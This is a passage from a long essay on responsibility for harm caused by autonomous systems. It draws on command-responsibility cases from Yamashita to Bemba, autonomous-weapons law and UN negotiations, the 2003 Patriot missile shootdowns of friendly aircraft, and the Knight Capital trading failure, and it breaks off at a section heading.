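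Kiener applies this to AI. In another version of his car story, a glitch in Dan's settings makes the car speed up. If it hadn't, a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same. Dan must answer for the crash and Carol need not, because her system only stood ready to cause it. The objection to the deployment argument is that a person beside an off-switch also only stands ready.

The comparison isn't exact. Black could have made Jones act, but Jones was going to act anyway, so Black's power made no difference to the result. A supervisor can prevent the harm, so whether she uses her power may determine whether it happens. If Black instead had a button that stops Jones, and saw Jones raise a gun, he would be to blame for letting the shooting happen, provided he had a duty to protect the victim and enough time to press the button. Jones would still be the one who shot the victim. Likewise,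 the supervisor's power to stop the agent can make her responsible for an omission, on the conditions that apply to the lifeguard, but it doesn't make the agent's act hers.

Jones, however, is an adult who can take the blame. If he were replaced by an AI agent that can't, it might seem that the blame must pass to Black, since nobody else could take it.

A bull can't be blamed either. Suppose a farmer puts a dangerous bull in a field with a public footpath, and it gores a hiker. Another walker was standing by a gate and could have shut it in time, but he didn't know there was a bull. He doesn't become responsible just because the bull can't be. If he had seen what was about to happen and could safely have shut the gate, he would deserve as much blame for not doing it as he would if the danger had been a man with a knife.

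A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife is usually not responsible if the buyer stabs a neighbour with it, because the buyer made his own choice and should have chosen otherwise. No such choice comes between the farmer and the goring. The same goes for an AI agent, so long as it can't be responsible for what it does. The buyer's choice protects the shopkeeper because the buyer can be held responsible for it. Sparrow thought that a weapon's power to choose breaks the connection between the commander and the deaths, but by his own argument the weapon can't be held responsible for anything, so its choice doesn't protect the commander in the same way.

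So an AI agent's inability to take the blame strengthens the case against whoever deployed it, if the harm was foreseeable, but adds nothing to the case against someone who merely could have switched it off. A night-shift supervisor who had no say in the deployment is in the walker's position, except that monitoring the agent is her job.

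## Commanders who failed to stop crimes, from Yamashita to Bemba

Soldiers often commit crimes that an officer could have stopped, and since 1945 courts have had to decide when to punish the officer. They apply the doctrine of command responsibility, which holds superiors criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. No other area of law comes as close to the premise that whoever could have switched an agent off is responsible for what it did. Because the penalty is prison or death, judges have generally looked for something near to blameworthiness before convicting.

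### A general who had lost control

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of the Japanese army in the Philippines on 9 October 1944, eleven days before American troops landed there. Over the following months, forces under his command murdered, raped and tortured civilians and prisoners on an enormous scale. Some of the worst killing happened in Manila in February 1945, while Yamashita was in the mountains of northern Luzon. He had ordered his forces to leave the city, but a rear admiral stayed to fight there with thousands of naval troops.

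After the surrender, a commission of five American generals, none of them a lawyer, tried Yamashita. He was charged with failing in his duty to control his troops and permitting them to commit atrocities, but not with ordering the crimes or even knowing of them. The prosecutors argued that he must have consented to crimes so widespread. The commission held that a commander may be criminally liable if such crimes are widespread and he makes no effective attempt to discover and control them, and it sentenced Yamashita to hang.

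The US Supreme Court rejected Yamashita's petition on 4 February 1946. Chief Justice Stone wrote the opinion, and Justices Murphy and Rutledge dissented, according to the law report reproduced by the history website PHDN. Stone held that the law of war requires a commander to take such measures as are within his power and appropriate in the circumstances to protect prisoners and civilians. But the Court decided only that the commission had authority to try Yamashita for breaching this duty, and it left the military to assess the evidence. It did not hold that a commander is guilty of whatever his troops do, although people often cite the case for that rule and the commission came uncomfortably close to it.

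Murphy's dissent concerns a commander who had lost the power to stop his troops. American forces, he wrote, had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and his control of his army. Having succeeded, they condemned him for being "inefficient in maintaining control of your troops". Rutledge objected mainly to the unfairness of the trial, but he also complained that nobody had made clear whether the offence was knowingly leaving troops to commit crimes or negligently failing to find out about them.

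Both objections seem to me legally right, or at least seem to identify what a fair court would have had to settle first. Historians still dispute how much Yamashita knew and how much he could have done. If his orders no longer reached the troops in Manila, he had the authority to stop them but not the ability. That would not excuse anything he neglected while his orders still got through. Similarly, someone who sends out an armed drone knowing that the enemy will probably jam its radio link can't use the jamming as an excuse if he could have programmed the drone to return when it lost contact.

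### Influence is not control

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) gave the doctrine a much clearer shape. Its leading case concerned Čelebići, a prison camp in central Bosnia where guards killed, tortured and raped Bosnian Serb prisoners in 1992. In 1998 the trial judges set out three elements, all of which the prosecution must prove:

1. The accused was the superior of the people who committed the crime, with effective control over them.
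2. He knew, or had reason to know, that they were about to commit the crime or had done so.
3. He failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish them.

The judges convicted Zdravko Mucić, who commanded the camp, but acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated Bosnian forces in the area. On appeal, the prosecution argued that Delalić's influence was enough to make him a superior. The appeal judges disagreed, the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR) reported, and his acquittal stood, according to ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Celebici case* (2001). According to the key passage in IRMCT's *Effective control v. substantial influence*, an entry in the case-law database of the tribunal's successor, effective control means the "material abilities" to prevent subordinates' offences or punish the offenders, and even substantial influence falls short of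 it.

This test depends on what a person could actually do, so formal rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for effective control. In a company, the test would cover an engineer who can revoke an agent's credentials, but not a consultant whose advice the company usually takes. It would also protect an employee whom the company uses as a moral crumple zone, to take the blame for something they had little control over, which is a good reason to want a similar test outside the army.

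The words "or punish" have no counterpart in the deployment argument. A commander who first hears of a massacre the next morning could not have prevented it, but he commits an offence if he then does nothing, partly because soldiers who get away with one massacre are more likely to commit another. Nobody can punish an AI agent in this sense, but a deployer can investigate, report the incident, and change or withdraw the agent. A deployer who failed to do so could well be to blame for the next incident, though not for the harm already done.

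### What a commander has to find out

The appeal judges in Čelebići also held that a superior "had reason to know" only if information available to him put him on notice. That information could be quite general. A report that some soldiers were violent or unstable, or had been drinking before a mission, might be enough, even if the superior had never read it. But the judges refused to convict a superior merely for neglecting to acquire information.

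Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), is stricter with military commanders than with civilian superiors. It covers commanders who knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" about the crimes. In 2009, ICC judges read this as requiring commanders to take active steps to find out what their troops are doing, even if no information has reached them. The article covers civilian superiors only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

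| What happened | ICTY: "had reason to know" | Article 28: military commander | Article 28: civilian superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear warning arrived and the superior never read it | Yes | Yes | Only if he suspected what it contained and chose not to look |
| The superior heard that his men had been drinking before a mission | Possibly | Probably | Probably not |
| The superior set up no system of reports, so he heard nothing | No | Yes, on the 2009 reading, if a proper system would have told him | No |

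The last row matters for anyone who runs an AI agent, because under the ICTY's rule a deployer that keeps no logs is safer from liability than one that keeps logs and ignores them. The military standard in Article 28 removes this bad incentive. It also fits the ordinary knowledge condition better, since failing to ask is a poor excuse for someone whose job was to ask. But it is closer to negligence than criminal lawyers usually like, which may be why the governments that drafted the treaty confined it to people who command armed forces.

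### What a distant commander can reasonably do

Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese rebel movement, the Mouvement de libération du Congo (MLC). In October 2002 he sent about 1,500 of its troops into the Central African Republic to help the country's president put down a coup attempt. The troops murdered, raped and looted until they left the following March. Bemba mostly stayed in Congo, but he could reach his officers by radio and satellite phone.

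The ICC's trial judges convicted Bemba of murder, rape and pillaging on 21 March 2016, according to the ICC's *Non-authoritative summary of appeal judgment* (2018), and later sentenced him to 18 years. They found that he had effective control and knew about the crimes. He had visited the troops and warned them about misconduct, set up an inquiry, and had seven soldiers tried for looting. The judges thought these measures were grossly inadequate and that he took them largely to protect his movement's reputation. They also pointed out that he could have brought the troops home, and had talked about doing so as early as November 2002. His power to withdraw them was comparable to the power to switch off an AI agent, and he had months to use it.

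On 8 June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. One reason was that the trial judges had convicted him of specific acts outside the charges. The other concerned what he could reasonably have done, and the ICC's announcement referred to "the limitations he faced" in investigating and prosecuting crimes as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country. *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018), a military-justice blog post, quotes the majority's holding that judges can't fault a commander's measures "merely because of shortfalls in their execution". A commander who sets up an independent inquiry has to let it work without interference.

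The majority in Bemba said a commander need not take every conceivable measure. He may weigh a measure's benefits against its drawbacks and choose the one that disrupts his operations least, so long as he can reasonably expect it to prevent or repress the crimes. For a deployer, this would mean that an agent's first mistake doesn't always require a complete shutdown. If an agent has sent a customer someone else's invoice, removing its access to invoices may be enough. But if the deployer then hears that the agent is still leaking customers' details, it is no longer reasonable to rely on that narrow fix.

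Many lawyers disliked the acquittal. International Justice Monitor (2018) notes that the harsh criticism began within the appeal panel. A commentary in ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues that Article 28 requires "all" necessary and reasonable measures, and that the majority set the bar quite low. Amnesty International Netherlands' *Making sense of command responsibility* objects that a commander's motives can help show whether his measures were reasonable, and that the judgment did not adequately address the questions raised by his remoteness. The Rwanda tribunal had been less forgiving of difficult circumstances. In a 2011 judgment excerpted by Case Matrix Network, it held that a crisis does not relieve a superior of his duty, although what he must do depends on how much control he has.

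The majority was right that a commander isn't guilty merely because his measures failed. Its reasoning about distance is much weaker. Bemba chose to send his troops abroad, and could foresee that crimes there would be hard to investigate. If distance reduces what a commander must do later, he should have to do more beforehand, such as sending military police with the troops. He could also still have ordered the troops home. A company that runs an agent inside other firms' systems, where it can't inspect the results, has likewise made its own oversight difficult.

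Bemba's case is a problem for the deployment argument. He chose to deploy the troops and could have recalled them, and the trial judges found that he knew what they were doing. The appeals majority acquitted him because his measures had not been proved inadequate, so it did not decide whether the findings on control and knowledge were sound. Delalić was acquitted for lack of control, but even a commander with complete control would be acquitted if he had no way of knowing about the crimes. The power to stop crimes is one element of command responsibility, and no modern court has treated it as sufficient.

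There is also some doubt about what a convicted commander is guilty of. In the 2005 case of the Bosnian general Sefer Halilović, ICTY judges said that a commander is responsible for his own failure to act and does not share his soldiers' guilt. That resembles the weak reading of the deployment argument. The ICC convicted Bemba of the murders and rapes themselves, which is nearer to the strong reading. But Article 28 also requires that the crimes happened "as a result of" the commander's failure to exercise control properly, and judges have disagreed about how strong this causal link must be.

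### When the subordinate is a machine

Suppose a commander sends out an autonomous weapon and it kills people who are surrendering, as in Sparrow's thought experiment. It is tempting to treat the weapon as a soldier and ask whether the commander controlled it, knew about the danger and took reasonable measures. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that the law doesn't allow this:

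1. A superior has command responsibility only if a subordinate commits a crime.
2. A crime requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent.
3. A machine has no such state of mind.

Therefore no commander has command responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does.

The argument is sound as a reading of current law. *Mind the Gap* adds that the doctrine would work badly even if the law treated the machine's act as a crime. The weapon might act too fast for the commander to intervene, he might be unable to predict what it would do, and he could not punish it. Civil claims would help little, because armed forces and their contractors often have legal immunity and victims in a distant country can rarely afford to sue. The report concludes that governments should ban fully autonomous weapons.

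Command responsibility still applies when a person uses the weapon to commit a crime. If a lieutenant deliberately launches it at a market, a colonel who could have stopped him may be responsible for the crime. The difficult cases are those in which no person committed a crime.

Human Rights Watch's extra points are weaker than its main one because they show that the commander would sometimes be innocent, which is also true when the subordinates are human. If Sparrow's commander had read about the failed trials with white flags, he had reason to know. If he could have kept the weapon away from places where enemy soldiers were likely to surrender, he had a reasonable measure available. The farmer was responsible for his bull even though the bull committed no crime. A legislature could fill this part of the gap in the same way, by making commanders responsible when a machine does something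 that would be a crime if a soldier did it, on the same conditions of control, knowledge and reasonable measures.

### The commander as the attacker

Some lawyers reply that a commander can be responsible without a subordinate, because an autonomous weapon is a weapon and whoever launches it carries out the attack. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. A commander who launches such a weapon into a city is a direct perpetrator.

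The case of Milan Martić shows how this works without AI. In May 1995 Martić, the leader of a breakaway Serb region in Croatia, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb that killed seven people. The rockets were unguided, carried cluster bombs, and were fired from near the edge of their range, where they could land hundreds of metres from the aiming point. Martić could not choose who would die, and nobody could recall a rocket after launch. The ICTY still convicted him in 2007, because he knew what such rockets do when fired at a city. His guilt came entirely from the decision to launch, so the case is a strong precedent for the deployment half of the deployment argument. But his guilt depended on what he knew about the weapon, and the deployment argument does not include knowledge.

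Most autonomous weapons would be harder to condemn than Martić's rockets, since their makers intend them to be more accurate. Suppose a weapon mistakes an ambulance for a military vehicle once in every 500 attacks. A commander who orders 50 attacks has about a 10% chance of hitting at least one ambulance (1 − 0.998⁵⁰). If he orders 2,000, the chance is about 98%. He does not intend to hit any ambulance, and in each attack he can honestly say that he probably won't hit one.

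Whether the commander who orders 50 attacks is a criminal depends on the mental element the court requires. The ICTY held in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians but negligence was not. A reckless person knows of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. The ICC's general rule is more demanding. It requires intent, or awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which its appeal judges have interpreted as virtual certainty. Under that rule, the commander of the 50 attacks is almost certainly not guilty.

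The answer is the same for 2,000 attacks, even though the commander can then be nearly certain that an ambulance will be hit. Armies that fire thousands of ordinary shells also know that some will land on civilians, but that knowledge doesn't make every shell a crime. The legal test is whether each attack was aimed at a lawful target, with feasible precautions and without excessive expected harm to civilians. If the commander ignored a cheap software update that would have halved the error, he can fairly be called reckless. If he didn't know about the error because he hadn't read the manual, he is merely negligent, and by either court's standard he is probably not a direct perpetrator.

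Treating the commander as the attacker closes the gap for deliberate and reckless launches. *Mind the Gap* accepts that a commander who deliberately uses a robot to commit a crime would be guilty. That leaves the careless commander and the careful one whose weapon goes wrong anyway. Only the careless one presents a problem for criminal law, because punishing a careful commander would mean punishing somebody for bad luck.

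### States that pay

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in 2016 that states should pay instead. She pointed out that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anybody having acted intentionally or recklessly, leaving no war criminal to convict. In domestic law, a factory that injures people may have to compensate them even though nobody there committed a crime. Crootof suggested a similar category in international law, "war torts", to cover serious violations of the law of war for which a state is responsible. She later extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks.

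Crootof's proposal to make the state liable is a good answer to who should pay. The state chose to build or buy the weapon, gains a military advantage from it, and has more money than any general. A duty to pay could also encourage it to test more carefully. Because the proposal separates liability from blame, it doesn't require an off-switch or a person who foresaw the harm, but it also doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame.

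The obstacle to Crootof's scheme is persuading states to accept it. States are already responsible for their armed forces' violations of the law of war, but individual victims usually have no court in which to enforce that responsibility. Governments would have to create one, or some other way for victims to collect compensation from them.

### Human judgment in Washington and Geneva

Governments have so far put more effort into rules for using autonomous weapons than into rules about who is responsible afterwards. The main US rule, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 (version of 25 January 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. American diplomats told other governments in 2018 that human judgment need not mean manual control of the weapon, so a commander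 may exercise it by deciding where and when to send the weapon and what it may attack.

The directive also requires realistic testing, senior review before development and again before fielding, and clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off. If a weapon can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions. People who authorise or operate such weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive defines an operator as a person, as quoted in Sari (2026), a working paper on how autonomous weapons select targets. These requirements give commanders duties that apply before any harm occurs, and evidence that someone ignored them could help to prove recklessness. But the directive creates no new crime and no right to compensation.

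The 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since the middle of the last decade. On 21 November 2026 they again failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and others was enough to block one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The states instead gave a group of governmental experts 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument, and will decide at the end whether it should be binding.

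The experts can start from a draft that already addresses responsibility. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, says that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible "for their decisions with regard to LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapon systems), because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. It says states must ensure individual accountability, partly by operating the weapons under a responsible chain of human command. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of a session on 3 September 2026, records Armenia welcoming that a later draft had kept human responsibility and accountability. The experts adopted their report the next day.

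The phrase "for their decisions" makes a commander responsible for choosing to use the weapon and for how he used it, but not for each thing the weapon then does. It also leaves open what happens when every human decision was lawful and the weapon still killed the wrong people. The draft refers that question to "applicable international law", which is where *Mind the Gap* found the gap. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the statement about machines but told the experts that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control.

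The December draft is more concrete on control. It would prohibit the use of a weapon whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It recommends limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements. It also says states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapons "in a timely manner", and/or build weapons that can destroy or disable themselves. A weapon could satisfy the second option even if nobody could stop it. In a statement for Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty, *Mind the Gap*'s lead author, urged governments to keep the text's provisions on the chain of command, operational limits and the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon.

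It may be hard to say who could switch off an autonomous weapon. The experts' September report describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that in a network of sensors, analytical software and launchers, the combination can change from one attack to the next. An air force radar may detect the target, software run by an intelligence unit may select it, and an army battery may fire. Each commander can switch off his own part. Under the Čelebići test, a commander has effective control only if he has the material ability to prevent the harm. Switching off one part might not have prevented it if the network could have found another radar or battery.

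Some governments also want the text to change as little as possible. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record, before the experts adopted their report, its understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and that references to human judgment and control do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

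## The Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

Since January 1984, the US Army has had an air defence system, Patriot, that can fire without anyone's approval. Each battery has a radar, missile launchers, and a control station where a small crew watches a screen. Patriot's software is far simpler than an AI agent, but its off-switch raises much the same problem. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if a person authorises the shot (a human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless a person halts it (a human "on the loop").

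During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one in automatic mode and one in semi-automatic mode, killing three airmen. Nobody meant to shoot down friendly aircraft, so the dispute is over who deserves blame for carelessness and who must answer for the deaths.

### A jet coming in to land

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The crew of a Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. The battery's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew's screen showed it heading straight for them. The battery sent an electronic query, identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, but received no answer. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they did. They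 had about a minute to decide, according to the summary of the RAF's inquiry in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) points out that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so it could fire on the Tornado only if somebody approved the shot. Scharre's later book, *Army of None*, describes the officer who approved it, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. She had two enlisted soldiers beside her and older equipment than she had trained on. She radioed other Patriot units to ask whether they could see the missile. None could, but their radars might have been in the wrong place to see it.

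The lieutenant could have stopped the launch by doing nothing. The RAF board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. So she had a working switch, the authority to use it, and enough time. But she had no reason to think that the screen was wrong or that waiting was safe, since a real missile might have killed her crew. She was in the same position as the nurse whose bottle the factory had mislabelled. A human in the loop is supposed to approve what the system actually does, but she approved the destruction of a missile and the system shot down a friendly aircraft.

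### An order to get ready

As a precaution, the Army quickly ordered batteries to use semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles. Batteries also put their launchers on standby, so they could track a target but not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before any shot. Some batteries stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which often arrive too fast for a person to approve each launch.

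On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier when a Patriot unit picked up a false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only for the batteries to prepare. But in automatic mode, a launcher that is ready fires at once. Two missiles launched, and when their seekers found no ballistic missile, they locked on to White's jet. His IFF was working, and according to *Army of None*, the Patriot's radar showed him as an aircraft.

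The official account differs slightly. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that two batteries and the command post all mistook the jet itself for a missile. Each report made the other crews "increasingly confident". On either account, the agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. If interference between radars was to blame, two batteries could have made the same mistake for the same reason.

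The director had an effective off-switch in one respect, since the launchers were already off and he had only to leave them that way. The standby rule was a sensible precaution, but combined with automatic mode it meant that his order to get ready was in effect an order to fire. Hawley says the director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the heat of the moment. The five tests for an off-switch assume that its holder knows what the control does, and the director didn't when he gave the order.

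An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, so there was still a chance to prevent the shootdown after launch. An Army board decided that there had been enough evidence to abort, and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and he is probably right. The director had seconds to work out that his order had launched the missiles, that the target didn't exist, and that a friendly pilot was in the way.

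### Watching a machine that is usually right

The difficulty with such a job was well known before the first Patriot went into service. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described what happens when engineers automate a task and leave a person to watch for failures. Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Skills also fade without use, so an expert operator may become a novice again after months of monitoring. Yet the operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires better than average skill.

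Operators also need time to understand what is going on. Bainbridge noted that people who ran industrial plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The lieutenant had only a minute. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence school, described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

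Bainbridge pointed out that engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, and then ask a person to check those decisions. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. Suppose that a machine is right about nine targets in ten, and an operator using the same data would be right about seven. If the operator can't tell which of the machine's answers are wrong, she does best by always agreeing with it. Her approval improves the result only if she has information that the machine lacks. The same is true of a driver supervising a self-driving car.

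The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the lieutenant had no data link to headquarters. The link would have shown her a wider picture of the sky, and the RAF board thought her crew would then have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Without it, she approved the software's conclusion with little information beyond what the software had used.

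Her training had the same effect. The board found that the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that the training focused on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms. Hawley reports that an Army inquiry criticised "rote drills". In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is set to.

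The system's record against ballistic missiles also encouraged trust. In *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriots in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against the friendly jets. So the only target they fired at as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, which had been misidentified. Ballistic missiles follow an arc quite unlike an aircraft's path, so success against them was no evidence that the software could tell a diving missile from a jet coming in to land.

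Even a very low error rate would have been dangerous. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the war's first 30 days. If the software had mistaken one flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would have produced about two false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly one alarm in five would have been false, which is roughly what happened. The board thought largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to skies with many friendly aircraft.

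### Who could have foreseen it

UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last e-mail home, named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns. A Patriot misidentifying a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile is a specific type of harm, and it suggests obvious precautions. The people who set the terms for deploying the batteries had more reason than White to expect it.

| Decision | Whose it was | How foreseeable was the harm? |
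|---|---|---|
| Training crews to fire early and trust the software | Army air defence leaders and trainers | Very: there were close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, and similar incidents in later tests |
| Setting criteria so broad that a descending jet fitted them | The Army and the system's developers | Very: operational tests had revealed the risk |
| Relying on an IFF system that worked badly | The Pentagon and the armed services | Very: it had failed in many exercises |
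| Using a battery without its data link | Commanders in the Gulf | Fairly: they could have known that its crew would see less |
| Routing aircraft without allowing for Patriot positions | Air planners | Fairly, given the other weaknesses |
| Spacing batteries along the road to Baghdad | Commanders in Iraq | Less: false tracks from interference were a surprise |
| Combining standby with automatic mode | Commanders, after the first accident | Fairly, but they had only days to think about it |

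Nobody took the simple precaution of narrowing the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. The criteria covered the many types available worldwide, and the Ministry of Defence summary says they should have been much tighter, based on the known threat from Iraq. *Army of None* adds that testers had found that Patriot might mistake an aircraft for such a missile, but nobody corrected the fault or told the operators about it in training.

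The Tornado's encrypted IFF had probably lost power, without any warning in the cockpit. The battery had never received the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF. *Army of None* concludes that the battery couldn't have recognised the Tornado even with its IFF on, but the RAF board found that the battery's encrypted equipment was working and that a reply from the Tornado would have prevented the launch. The British side therefore bears part of the responsibility. It had checked the Tornado's equipment on the ground but had no procedure that would reliably have revealed a failure in the air.

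Hawley is the best witness on what the Army knew. His studies before 1984 suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the software couldn't handle ambiguous cases. The software's logic came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. In 1991, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army became confident in it. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper and argued the point with the developers of the system and its training, but "got nowhere". After the 2003 war, an investigator told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

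That investigator was being generous, since a general warning about automation doesn't predict a specific order to a specific launcher. But blame doesn't require a prediction that specific. The generals may never have seen the paper, but they would still have had the close calls and test results as warnings. A standard like the one for military commanders, who must take steps to find out what is going on, would apply to them.

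*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, argues that the blame goes back further, to the people who designed and bought the system. It traces the shootdowns to a way of buying software in which the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, did not test the software with operators until the design was almost finished and too expensive to change. It argues that even more experienced operators probably could not have reduced the risk much. This seems too kind to the people who ran Patriot after they bought it. They could have trained crews to spot false alarms without changing the design. A crew that had practised this might well have waited, which would probably have saved the Tornado.

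The foreseeable and avoidable mistakes were in how the Army deployed the Patriots, and they don't show that sending them to Iraq was wrong. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles did any damage.

### Nobody charged

Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The lieutenant had stayed at her post, and her battery went on to shoot down more Iraqi missiles. In White's case, NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a finding that soldiers had violated launch procedures. But a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted, so the Army apparently never issued the reprimand its board had recommended.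 White's father, a former combat pilot, said he didn't hold the "young men" responsible.

It was right to spare the crews. The Army didn't use them as a moral crumple zone, although that board came close to doing so with the director. But no inquiry identified a senior officer who should have acted on the warnings. Hawley's team was probably right to trace the crews' mistakes to earlier decisions by concept developers, software engineers, procedure writers, testers, trainers and unit commanders, but it didn't name anyone.

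The facts of the Tornado case suggest that people were still responsible for the accident, even though responsibility was spread over all these offices. A working IFF would have prevented the launch, and tighter criteria or a more patient and better-informed crew probably would have too. Several offices therefore can't say that the accident would have happened without their mistake. The mistakes of other offices don't reduce an office's own blame, just as the slow supervisor's mistake didn't reduce the deployer's. The officers who kept up the policy of trusting the system after 1991 very likely met both the control condition and the knowledge condition.

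Answerability was weaker than it needed to be. A British minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single factor caused the Tornado's loss, and the ministry's six-page summary explains the main causes. Central Command took more than 20 months to release a summary of White's case, and that summary didn't explain why the operators were fooled. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. When MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) asked Raytheon about the accidents, a spokesman emphasised problems outside the company and said only the Army could discuss the repairs. The Army wouldn't comment beyond its official reports.

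After White's death, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and Patriots launched nothing more in that war. This worked partly by luck, because no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley says there is often too little time to ask permission to shoot one down. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. The RAF recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

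Training improved less. Instructors now teach crews to question the system's identifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still moved on before they became experts. In tests of new software, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes as in 2003, especially when events didn't follow the script. An officer who sends out a half-trained crew today has much less excuse than one who did so in 2003, because the Army has seen what can happen.

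## Two trading failures: Knight Capital and Quoine

Unlike the Patriot lieutenant, staff at the American stockbroker Knight Capital had time to act. On 1 August 2012 they learned within minutes that their trading had gone badly wrong, but their software kept sending orders for three-quarters of an hour. In April 2017 a program belonging to the company B2C2 sold cryptocurrency overnight at about 250 times the market price while nobody was watching. Both programs were simpler than an AI agent, but they too acted without anyone approving each step. The legal disputes were about liability. One was over whether Knight had broken the rules for deploying such software, and the other was over whether a trade that no human had seen was binding.

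### The eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, traced the failure to an old function in SMARS called Power Peg (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders even when the customer's order had been filled.

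In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, or setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed it in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check, and nobody noticed. The flag now started the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

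Over the 45 minutes after the market opened, Power Peg processed 212 customer orders. It sent millions of orders to fill them, which produced 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. These trades were for more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't have. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

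### Forty-five minutes

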